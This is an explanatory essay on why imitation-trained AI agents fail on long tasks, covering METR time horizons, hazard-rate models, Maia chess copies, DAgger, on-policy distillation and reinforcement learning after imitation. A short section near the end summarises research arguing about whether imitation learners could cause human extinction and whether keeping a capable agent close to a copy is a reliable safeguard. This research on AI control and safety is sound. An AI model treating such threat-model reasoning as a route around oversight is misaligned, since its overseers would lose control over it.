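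For a buyer with one 500-step job, the agent gains most of its value as its accuracy per step rises from 99.5 to 99.9 percent, much as the robot suddenly became able to turn a key. A buyer with many different jobs would also see steadier improvement here.

In the experiments, small models that were nearly perfect on a single turn soon made mistakes in longer runs, while larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. Accuracy per step also fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at a later turn. The model made more errors when its history contained more of them. Using a larger model did not remove this effect.

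This is compounding error in a language model, but the cause may be imitation itself rather than unfamiliar situations. In human text, a page with several arithmetic errors is more likely than average to contain another, so a model that predicts text faithfully should assign a higher probability to another error after several. If this is the cause, training the model to imitate text more faithfully would not reduce the compounding.

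Models that reason before they answer were largely unaffected and could also carry out much longer tasks in one turn. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Most of the leading models of 2026 are of this kind, so the experiments with simpler models overstate the problem for current agents.

### The half-life of an agent

Real tasks seldom divide into equal steps. METR therefore measures a task by the time a human expert needs to do it. It tests AI agents on more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that relates each agent's success rate to that time. An agent's *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. An agent with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent usually works several times faster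 than the expert.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple model fitted METR's early data well. In his model, the agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* compares this to radioactive decay and explains that it could happen if a task consists of a series of steps and failing any one of them ends the attempt.

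The chance of failing in the next minute, for an agent that has not failed yet, is called the *hazard rate*. If it is constant, the success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50),

where T50 is the 50 percent time horizon, which serves as the agent's half-life. An agent that succeeds half the time at one hour succeeds a quarter of the time at two hours and an eighth at three.

One number now determines the whole curve. To find T80, the length at which the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, set S equal to 0.8:

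T80 = T50 · log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 · T50.

So the 50 percent horizon, or half-life, should always be about 3.1 times the 80 percent horizon. By the same calculation, it should be about 69 times the 99 percent horizon. The half-life therefore overstates the length of task that a user can rely on an agent to finish. An agent with a half-life of an eight-hour working day would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about seven minutes.

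### Testing the ratio of 3.1

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's figures for two OpenAI models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Constant hazard | | | 3.1 |

Both ratios are well above 3.1, so these agents succeed less often on short tasks, and more often on long ones, than a constant-hazard model with the same half-life would predict.

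Ord has since changed his view. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who allowed the hazard rate to change during a task. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which adds one number, κ:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ).

The hazard is constant if κ is 1. If κ is lower, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and the ratio of the two horizons becomes 3.1^(1/κ). *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost, gives Hamilton's estimates of κ as about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, which would put the ratio between 3.5 and 6.6. The ratios for o3 and GPT-5 correspond to κ values of about 0.74 and 0.67. Hamilton's estimate for people is only 0.37.

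The difference matters most to someone who needs high reliability.

| Length of task | Success with constant hazard | Success with κ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| A hundredth of the half-life | 99.3% | 97% |
| A tenth of the half-life | 93% | 86% |
| The half-life | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the half-life | 6% | 17% |

For GPT-5, the constant-hazard model gives a 99 percent horizon of two minutes, and the Weibull curve gives about 15 seconds. Neither figure is a measurement, and METR says it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure a 99 percent horizon.

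A falling hazard might mean that an agent gets steadier once it has settled into a task, or only that the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones, which would produce the same curve. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of about once an hour on half of its tasks and about once in ten hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 80 percent at about 26 minutes and 50 percent at about 108 minutes, a ratio of 4.1. The overall hazard falls because the attempts on hard tasks fail sooner, so most of those that reach the end of a long task are on easy ones.

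There is good evidence for such a mixture. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon (those that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours), always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So an agent with a 50 percent success rate is often quite predictable on a particular task, and a user who knows which tasks it can do may get far more from it than the average suggests.

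*The Half-Life Tax* also reports that κ does not depend on model size. Larger models have a lower hazard rate, but the curve keeps its shape. If so, a fall in the hazard rate multiplies the horizons at 50, 80 and 99 percent by the same factor. METR similarly reports that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have followed very similar trends. These findings are evidence against a general threshold at which agents suddenly become useful, because the horizons at different levels of reliability lengthen together.

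### How far to trust the horizons

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. This is further evidence against a constant hazard, which would make failure many times as likely on the longer tasks. The result also weakens the test of the ratio, because the 80 percent horizons of both o3 and GPT-5 fall within this range, where difficulty barely changes with length and a small error in the measured success rate can change the estimated horizon a lot.

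The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of only the people who completed a task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The ratio should also be fairly safe, since an error that scales all human times equally scales both horizons equally.

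METR's tasks are too easy to measure newer models reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described such abilities as increasingly hard to measure. The ratio of 3.1 has failed for two models from 2025, and nobody can yet test it properly on the best models of late 2026.

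METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, since they are self-contained and a program can check the result. In follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their results as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Converting a general ability score into hours adds error to the extrapolation, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference between tidy tests and daily work.

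### Right every time

Most tests score a model by the share of questions it gets right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure how often a model gets an easy question right every time. The exam has 544 questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. The researchers used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, 16 correct answers in all.

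The best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent on the 16-answer measure. The table compares the results of five of the 18 models with what we would expect if every answer had the same independent risk of error.

| Model | One try | All 16 right, if errors were independent | All 16 right, actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
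| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

Small differences in accuracy on one try become large ones when a model has to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries must be right. But every model does much better than it would if its errors were independent, because they cluster on particular questions. About half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions where its answers varied.

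The errors cluster much less within families. Failing one question only weakly predicted that a model would fail the other three, although they test the same skill. In most families where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it failed only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. So the model could do the task but still failed one version of it. An office that sees an agent succeed on one burst-pipe claim six times out of six therefore learns a lot about how the agent handles that claim, but less about how it will handle the next one.

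When a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element 40 percent of the time. The exam gives no credit for these near misses. Some smaller models worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different final answer, so their only error was on a key token.

Extra reasoning made the models more consistent without changing what they had learned from human text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right 35.3 percent of the time at its low setting for reasoning effort and 67.6 percent at its highest. The benefit depended on the kind of question. For Gemini 4 Carbon, more effort raised the result from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on visual ones. Visual perception errors made up 73 percent of all wrong answers. Longer reasoning may not help a model that has misread the picture,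 because it still starts from the wrong facts.

These figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during the design of the exam. The researchers also had four people answer each of the original questions once, using only pen and paper. People were right 90.8 percent of the time on the 136 questions in the final exam, even though the researchers had already dropped every question that fewer than three of the four got right. All four were right on 86 of the questions, or 63 percent. This result comes from four people answering once each rather than one person answering four times, but requiring perfect consistency would evidently make ordinary people look unreliable too.

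## Is a slightly impaired person a fair model of an imperfect copy?

The effect of a drink or a bad night on a worker can help to predict the value of an imperfect copy only if the two go wrong in similar ways. Premise 2 of the hypothesis assumes that they do. An equal error rate is not enough to establish this, because at least four other things have to match:

- which steps go wrong
- whether the errors are scattered or clustered
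- whether the worker notices an error in time to repair it
- whether the worker can slow down or ask for help with a hard case

One argument for the premise is that impairment acts like noise. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* speculates that harmful mutations make each step of the brain's computation slightly noisier. This would hardly affect recognising an object, which the brain does in a single pass, but would make a logic puzzle much harder, because each step depends on the last. If alcohol and lost sleep worked the same way, a slightly impaired person would resemble an imperfect copy that has a small chance of error at every step. But in the sleep studies, simple attention suffered more than reasoning, which suggests that lost sleep does not work this way.

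### A tired expert, a novice and a clone

| | Tired expert | Novice | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that go wrong | Mostly dull ones that need steady attention | Ones the novice hasn't learned | Ones that are rare in the recordings, or that depend on something the recordings leave out |
| Clustering | In time, as lapses become more common | By type of case | By type of case, sometimes with the same error every time |
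| Noticing errors | Knows what a good file looks like, but is less alert to slips | Often can't tell a good file from a bad one | Poor, unless the recordings include errors and repairs |
| Slowing down or asking for help | Can do both | Can do both, and colleagues expect it | Only as often as the demonstrator did |

These entries are expectations rather than measurements, because they draw on studies of different tasks and some rest only on common sense. The last row may matter most. A skilled claims handler rarely asks for help with a burst-pipe claim because she rarely needs it. An agent trained on her files learns to ask just as rarely, even though it makes more mistakes on these claims than she does. A tired handler can become more cautious when she finds the work hard, but the agent learned how cautious to be from someone who found it easy.

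Suppose four workers at the insurance office each handle 1,000 claims, making 40 choices per claim, and at first get 1 percent of the choices wrong, or 400 errors per worker. All the numbers here are invented.

| Worker | Where the 400 errors fall | What happens next | Claims spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired expert | Scattered over all claims | She notices and repairs 90% of them | 39 |
| Novice | Eight in each of 50 difficult claims | He passes 40 of the 50 to a senior colleague | 10 |
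| Clone A | Scattered over all claims | No repairs | 331 |
| Clone B | Ten in each of 40 unusual claims | No repairs | 40 |

An open-loop test would give all four workers the same score of 99 percent. Yet Clone A spoils more than eight times as many claims as the tired expert, only because the expert repairs most of her errors. Clone B seems about as good as the expert, but if the unusual claims are possible frauds worth ten times as much as ordinary ones, its 40 failures cost as much as 400 ordinary ones. The novice spoils the fewest claims but takes up a senior colleague's time. The damage a tired expert does is therefore a poor guide to the damage a clone with the same score would do.

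### Equal strength and different mistakes

Chess offers better evidence about which steps go wrong, because websites record millions of games with each player's rating. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) weakened Stockfish, then the computer world champion, by limiting how many moves ahead it could search, as chess sites commonly do to give people an opponent they can beat. If a weakened expert made the same mistakes as a weak player, the weaker versions should have been best at predicting weak players' moves.

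The 15 weakened versions of the chess program did not play like weaker people. They matched between 33 and 41 percent of human moves, and each matched strong players more often than weak ones. The strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, even though they played far better than those players. Stopping the training of another program, Leela, at an early stage did not produce human-like weakness either. One version of Leela matched 40 percent of moves whether the players were rated 1,100, 1,500 or 1,900.

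The researchers then trained nine networks, called Maia, to copy people. Each learned from 12 million games between players in a narrow band of ratings, with the bands ranging from about 1,100 to about 1,900. These copies matched 46 to 53 percent of human moves, and each was most accurate for players close to its own band. Two players can therefore win equally often while making different mistakes, and copying reproduced the mistakes of weaker players much better than handicapping an expert program did. But limiting a program's search is not much like giving a person alcohol, so this does not show how a drunk player's mistakes would compare with a copy's.

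A player who is short of time is closer to a mildly impaired person. *Chessformer* (2026) describes the latest Maia, whose training leaves out moves made under time pressure. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compared this Maia with a network that also received the time on the clock. The network with clock times matched human moves 1.3 percentage points more often overall, and 4.9 points more often when players had almost run out of time. Shuffling the clock times removed 4.3 of those 4.9 points, although the false times may themselves have made the network's predictions worse.

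If hurried players made their usual moves with some random slips added, the best guess at their next move would be the same whether or not it took the clock into account. The improvement from including the clock suggests that pressure changes their play in a partly predictable way. Similarly, a handler may follow one policy at nine in the morning and another at six in the evening. An agent trained on files from both times, without the time of day, will copy a mixture of the two policies.

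### The robot that copies only the failures

Christiano's *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, gives an example in which the most faithful copy is useless. A person shows a robot how to stack blocks. She succeeds 95 percent of the time, taking about three seconds. The rest of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it takes about ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over in almost exactly the way she does.

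By many definitions of closeness, the robot copies her best if it fails every time, because failure is the only outcome they share. The robot cannot succeed in three seconds, and she never takes ten seconds to succeed. The table compares a robot that always fails with one that stacks slowly in 95 percent of trials and fails in the rest.

| | Always fails | Usually stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing the same as the person in a given trial | 5% | 0.25% |
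| Squared Hellinger distance from the person, D² | 1.55 | 1.90 |
| Log loss on her recordings (bits per trial) | 18.93 | 19.15 |
| Piles completed | 0% | 95% |

(The log loss would be infinite for both robots if they gave her fast stack no probability at all, so the table allows each of them one chance in a million.)

On the first three measures, the useless robot is the better copy. Another common measure, the largest difference in the probability that any event occurs, is 0.95 for both robots. Under all of these measures, a slow success is no closer to a fast success than a collapse is, because they depend only on whether two behaviours are the same. The user cares about which behaviours achieve the same result. If the robot can match the person exactly, it satisfies both criteria. Under misspecification it can't, and the choice of measure determines which of her habits it keeps.

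An impaired person differs greatly from an imperfect copy. People who lose some ability usually keep their goal and look for another way to reach it. Someone with a sprained wrist would probably still try to build the pile of blocks, but more slowly. Behavioural cloning trains an agent only on the actions, so a copy that falls short may keep the parts that were easiest to reproduce.

Christiano suggests falling back on maximisation. A builder could infer what the person is trying to achieve and train the robot to achieve it, or a rater could score how well each attempt reproduces what the person meant to do. A slow stack would then get a high score, and a collapse would get a low one. He considers maximisation the only response that researchers really understand, but it has its own problems, so he thinks it is also worth trying to repair direct imitation.

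Defenders of imitation can reply that if the trouble is physical, the builder can record the person operating the robot by remote control, so that the robot can perform every recorded action. But a small model, too little data or a training run that gets stuck can still keep the robot from matching the person's policy. Defenders can also reply that these shortfalls need not make the robot prefer failure, and that a predictor close to the ideal would learn everything it could.

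Another reply is to choose a better measure, one that counts a ten-second stack as very close to a three-second one. This works for blocks, but nobody has an equally good measure for written answers, where a single word can matter more than a whole paragraph.

Under another proposal, the agent hands control to a person whenever her next action would teach it a lot. This would add the requests for help that a clone's recordings often lack. But it would not help the block-stacking robot, which can already predict what she will do and so would learn little from watching her.

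Christiano's example is extreme, because real robots can usually reproduce some of a demonstrator's successes. But a similar fault affected the robot arm that copied its demonstrators' opening pause and never moved.

### Copies that beat the people they copied

Imitation can also produce an agent better than its demonstrators. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each version of Maia plays above the level of the people it learned from. The version trained on players rated about 1,100 has held Lichess ratings of 1,446 in fast games and 1,510 in slower ones. Its 346-point lead in fast games corresponds to scoring about 88 percent of the available points against a 1,100-rated opponent.

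Anderson and colleagues compare this version to a committee of 1,100-rated players. Maia always plays the move it predicts is most likely, which tends to remove mistakes that only a few players make. Suppose 40 percent of players find the right move in a certain position, and the rest divide equally among ten different mistakes. A copy that chooses each move as often as the players do is right 40 percent of the time, while one that always plays the most common move is right every time.

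But suppose that in another position 45 percent of players find the right move and 55 percent fall into the same trap. The copy that plays the most common move falls into the trap every time and does worse than the average player. Choosing the most common action helps when the right action is more common than any single mistake, even if most people get it wrong, but does harm when one mistake is more common.

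In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) formalised this idea as a theorem and tested it experimentally. They assume that every expert faces the same situations and supplies an equal share of the data. An ideal copy that samples from the learned probabilities then earns the average of the experts' rewards, so it can never beat the best of them. To do better, it has to favour likely actions more strongly, which is done by lowering a setting called the *temperature*. As the temperature approaches zero, the copy almost always takes the most likely action.

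The researchers trained three networks on Lichess games, one each on players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500, and estimated each network's strength from 300 games against Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1,000 network reached a rating of about 1,450 to 1,500, and the 1,300 network also reached about 1,500. The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

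Lowering the first network's temperature raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 percent, but its average chance of winning rose by only 2.2 percentage points per position. Most of that increase came from large gains in a few positions, which fits Branwen's argument that rare decisions account for much of the difference in results.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity. A 1,000-rated player may be like a 1,500-rated player who makes random slips, but the same comparison doesn't hold between 1,500 and 2,000. In positions common enough to compare, the players the third network learned from did vary less in their choices. However, none of the three networks got much beyond 1,500, so part of the limit may have been the networks themselves, which had to keep track of the board from a written list of moves.

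Lowering the temperature made the copy less faithful by one measure but more useful, as it became stronger than the people it learned from. Always playing the most common move makes the copy's probabilities less like those of the players, and its log loss becomes very large whenever a player chooses something else. But its agreement rate rises, because the most common move is the best single guess. Fidelity and usefulness also moved in opposite directions with the blocks, where greater fidelity made the robot useless.

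### When everyone makes the same mistake

Cunningham gives the corresponding argument for estimates in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023). For numerical answers,

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread,

where the spread is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. Suppose that a repair will cost $10,000, and two handlers estimate $8,000 and $11,000. Their average, $9,500, is closer than either estimate. If they estimate $11,000 and $13,000 instead, the average is $12,000, which is worse than the better handler's figure. Averaging removes the part of the error on which people differ, and leaves the part they share.

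Chess players share many of their errors. The Maia team gives an example of a tempting but wrong move that Maia predicts players will keep making until they reach a rating of around 1,500. Even when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked for known human biases in Maia's play and found most of those it examined, including a preference for captures and checks, but not the human reluctance to move pieces backwards. Bad moves are still harder to predict than good ones, which *Maia-2* (2024) attributes to their greater randomness. So imitation can average away some human errors as noise, but the copy inherits others.

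Averaging seems to help less as the demonstrators get better. *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, a post by a Lichess user, reports how three versions of Maia did on 20,552 chess puzzles.

| Rating of the players copied | Puzzle rating of the copy |
|---|---|
| 1,100 | 1,336 |
| 1,500 | 1,362 |
| 1,900 | 1,363 |

The three versions chose the same move in most positions, so they usually succeeded or failed together. According to the post, the top and bottom versions were also less than 200 points apart in ordinary games. If so, the copy of 1,900-rated players was probably weaker than the people it copied, contrary to the Maia team's statement that every version plays above its level. One likely reason is that strong players solve tactical puzzles by thinking several moves ahead, while Maia chooses a move without looking ahead.

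Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, added that missing ability. Their program, Allie, learned from 91 million human games to predict each move and how long a person would think about it. One version then searched ahead for longer in positions where it predicted a person would take longer. Although it had learned only from people, this search let it play almost evenly against opponents rated about 2,500, in the top half percent of Lichess players. Versions that copied human moves without searching did not reach that level.

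Language models have other ways to surpass the people they copy. Cunningham points out that people mostly write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer to a question about fish will sound like a fish expert. The same applies to other subjects, and no one person is an expert in all of them. This fails on subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the people who write the most are the least accurate. He also suggests that a model could combine knowledge from several people, find patterns nobody had noticed, or draw on skills that people have but cannot put into words. In 2023 he found little clear evidence that any imitator could answer questions no human could.

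Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested some of these mechanisms in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. When 100 experts were each right about only 20 percent of the facts but made different mistakes, the trained model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert. Abreu and colleagues stress that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote may not remove them. The model could still beat every expert if the experts wrote mostly about subjects they knew, even when each knew only a small part of the whole.

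All this counts against using an impaired person as a general model of an imperfect copy. A copy trained on a hundred tired handlers might average out their individual slips, which a single tired handler cannot do. But if all hundred overlook the same kind of fraud, the copy will too, and it may do so more consistently than any of them.

### Copying people for safety

Some researchers hope to make AI safe by having it copy people we trust, so it matters to them whether a copy's errors resemble ordinary human weakness. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow extinction if they did, so an imitator that did both would be an extremely poor copy. They rebut six arguments to the contrary and contrast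 imitators with long-term planning agents, which developers train to be competent rather than human-like. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* adds that a faithful simulation of a trusted person could run faster as technology improves, and so become a superhuman safety researcher. But nobody has recordings of what people do with total power, and the block-stacking example shows that a copy that cannot match its demonstrator may do something she would never want. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that keeping a more capable agent close to a copy is not a reliable safeguard either. The case for safety therefore depends on how the copy behaves in rare and unfamiliar situations, which average fidelity hardly measures.

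## What restores the usefulness that copying errors take away?

In the recovery model, the long-run ratio of time off course to time on course is the error rate per step (ε) divided by the recovery rate (r), so halving ε helps as much as doubling r. If ε is 1 percent and r is 10 percent, an agent spends 9.1 percent of its time off course, and either change cuts this to 4.8 percent. A builder can also stop errors from reaching the task without changing the agent.

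| Remedy | Main effect | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger: the demonstrator says what to do in situations the agent reaches | Raises recovery | The demonstrator's time |
| On-policy distillation: a stronger model grades the agent's own text | Lowers the error rate and raises recovery | A stronger model |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation | Lowers the rate of errors that affect the result, and raises recovery | A way to tell success from failure |
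| Voting on each step | Removes errors before they affect the task | Several answers with independent errors |

The remedies for unstable machines also fit this scheme. Training on demonstrations that include disturbances makes an agent better at recovering from errors, and action chunking limits the effect of a bad response. A human checker also removes errors, but checking takes human effort.

### Asking the demonstrator about the agent's own mistakes

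DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", teaches a copy to handle situations that are missing from the demonstrator's recordings, such as a claim file without a police report. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Record the demonstrator doing the task and train a first copy on the recordings.
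2. Let the copy do the task.
3. Ask the demonstrator what she would have done in each situation the copy reached.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier data and train a new copy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the copy that does best in validation.

Let u be the task's recoverability, the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator then takes over. If the copy disagrees with her at a rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, then over H steps

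extra loss ≤ u·H·ε.

We can see why by starting with a run in which the demonstrator takes every step, then handing the steps to the copy one at a time from the beginning. Each handover adds a loss of at most u times the chance that the copy disagrees with the demonstrator at that step, and there are H handovers. With u = 2, an error rate ε of 1 percent and H = 100 steps, the copy loses at most two steps. Under the older bound for behavioural cloning, εH², it could lose all 100.

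The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is. Cloning's ε is measured on the situations the demonstrator encounters, and DAgger's on those the copy encounters. A low error rate may be harder to achieve on the copy's situations, because one policy has to handle both clean and botched files. Training in recovery also can't undo some mistakes, such as paying money to a fraudster. In those cases u can be as large as H, and DAgger's bound is then no better than cloning's.

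Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. Copies trained only on the person's own laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and the copies learned nothing from them about recovering. With DAgger, the copy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

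In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the plain copy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never showed it standing next to one. DAgger's copies got stuck too, but they then learned from the expert's answers how to get free. The gain was much smaller in reading handwritten words, where the copy used its guess at one letter to help with the next, and accuracy per letter rose from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. A wrong letter changes only a small part of the input for the next guess, so there was little compounding of errors to remove.

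DAgger takes a lot of human time. Each round of the kart experiment needed about 1,000 answers, at five per second of driving, so 15 rounds took about 50 minutes. A claims handler would need much longer for each answer. In theory, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uH, even with unlimited runs per round. For 40-choice claims with u = 2, that suggests something like 80 rounds. If each round covers 25 claims and she spends 30 seconds on each choice, the work would take her about 670 hours. The kart result suggests that far fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but each answer would still take her just as long.

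Sometimes corrections require no extra labelling. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies DAgger to a search system that collects several documents in turn to answer a question. The training data already list the right documents, so a program can work out the correct next step even after the system has fetched a wrong one.

### Grading a language model's own text

A small language model that learns only from a larger model's text has the same problem as the kart. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst-case error bound for such a student that grows with the square of its answer's length. The remedy is *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own answers and the larger model, the teacher, grades every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* acknowledges DAgger as an inspiration and compares the method to a chess coach who grades each of your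 own moves, whereas watching a grandmaster shows you excellent moves in positions you will rarely reach.

The grade for a token x that the student has written is

log(teacher's probability of x) − log(student's probability of x).

If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the grade is about −3.9, and training makes the student less likely to write that token there. The method concentrates on the few tokens that decide the result. In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher gave its lowest grades to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning and barely penalized the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from everything before it.

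Thinking Machines quotes results from the Qwen3 developers, who tried two ways of improving a student model already trained on a teacher model's text.

| Training | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Computing time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

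Reinforcement learning needs more computation here because it gives the student only one score per answer, without showing where the answer went wrong. In its replication, Thinking Machines raised a student from 60 to 70 percent on the mathematics test with about 77,000 prompts. It estimated, by extrapolating from earlier progress, that reaching 70 percent by imitating teacher-written text would have taken about two million prompts in all and 9 to 30 times as much computation.

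The results show that a builder can gain more by choosing where to match the teacher than by matching it ever more closely on the teacher's own text. They do not show that fidelity is unimportant, since the method is still imitation. The teacher can grade only what the student writes, so the method cannot reinforce a skill that the student never shows. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some failing runs recovered when the student first learned from the teacher's text in the ordinary way. It also questions whether the method will work for very long tasks.

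### Practice after imitation

Reinforcement learning can go further, because it rewards results even if the demonstrator would have achieved them differently. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of robot models, reports that further training on demonstrations is still the usual way to prepare a model for a particular robot, but that reinforcement learning from real use has recently become practical at scale.

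The company Physical Intelligence applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe the procedure:

1. Train the robot on demonstrations of the task.
2. Let it try the task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take control to correct a mistake.
3. Train a second network to predict, from any moment in an attempt, how long the robot still needs to succeed. Failed attempts count as very long.
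4. Label each action as good or bad by whether it shortened the predicted time by enough. If the prediction falls from 100 seconds to 95 during a two-second action, the robot has gained three seconds.
5. Train the robot on all the data with these labels, and ask it for "good" actions when it works.

The robot learns from its failures without learning to repeat them. On espresso and varied laundry, successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half. Success reached 90 percent or more on every task except varied laundry, and the robot once made espresso for 13 hours straight. The espresso failure rate was at most about 20 percent before it halved, so halving it raised successes per attempt by no more than about an eighth. Most of the increase in espresso successes per hour must have come from speed.

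The practice could also remove a particular fault. From one starting position, the robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no further demonstrations or corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97 percent of the time. Box assembly needed more data, and boxes per hour dropped after the first round before doubling by the end of the second. Earlier training on a large set of demonstrations had already used the good and bad labels, so the robot was not a pure copy when practice began, and the comparison measures only what practice on the real robot added.

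Amin and colleagues also found human corrections less useful than DAgger's theory implies. Taking control from a moving robot disrupts the task, people do not correct it consistently, and their corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. The team used corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to demonstrate solutions the robot would not have found.

*Achieve What You Imagined* compares a robot policy before and after reinforcement learning with feedback from a learned model of the world. Results differ greatly across the four tasks, which the average does not show.

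| Task | Success after imitation | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 22.0% | 68.0% |
| Duck | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push-T | 23.3% | 48.9% |
| Cup | 33.3% | 83.3% |

On three of the tasks the copy failed at least two times in three, and it was still good enough to learn from.

### Why practice can beat more imitation

It is not obvious why a language model should learn more from practice than from further training on the same human data. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied this with models that write summaries. They trained the models in two ways, both using people's choices between pairs of summaries. The direct method makes the preferred summaries more probable. The two-stage method first trains a *reward model* to score summaries, using the same choices. The language model then writes 25 summaries of each text and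 is trained to favour the highest-scoring one over the lowest-scoring one.

The two-stage method clearly outperformed the other, even when both started from the same model and made the same number of training updates. This is puzzling because the model's own summaries contain no new information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods should give the same result if training is perfect and the reward model can express exactly the same preferences as the language model.

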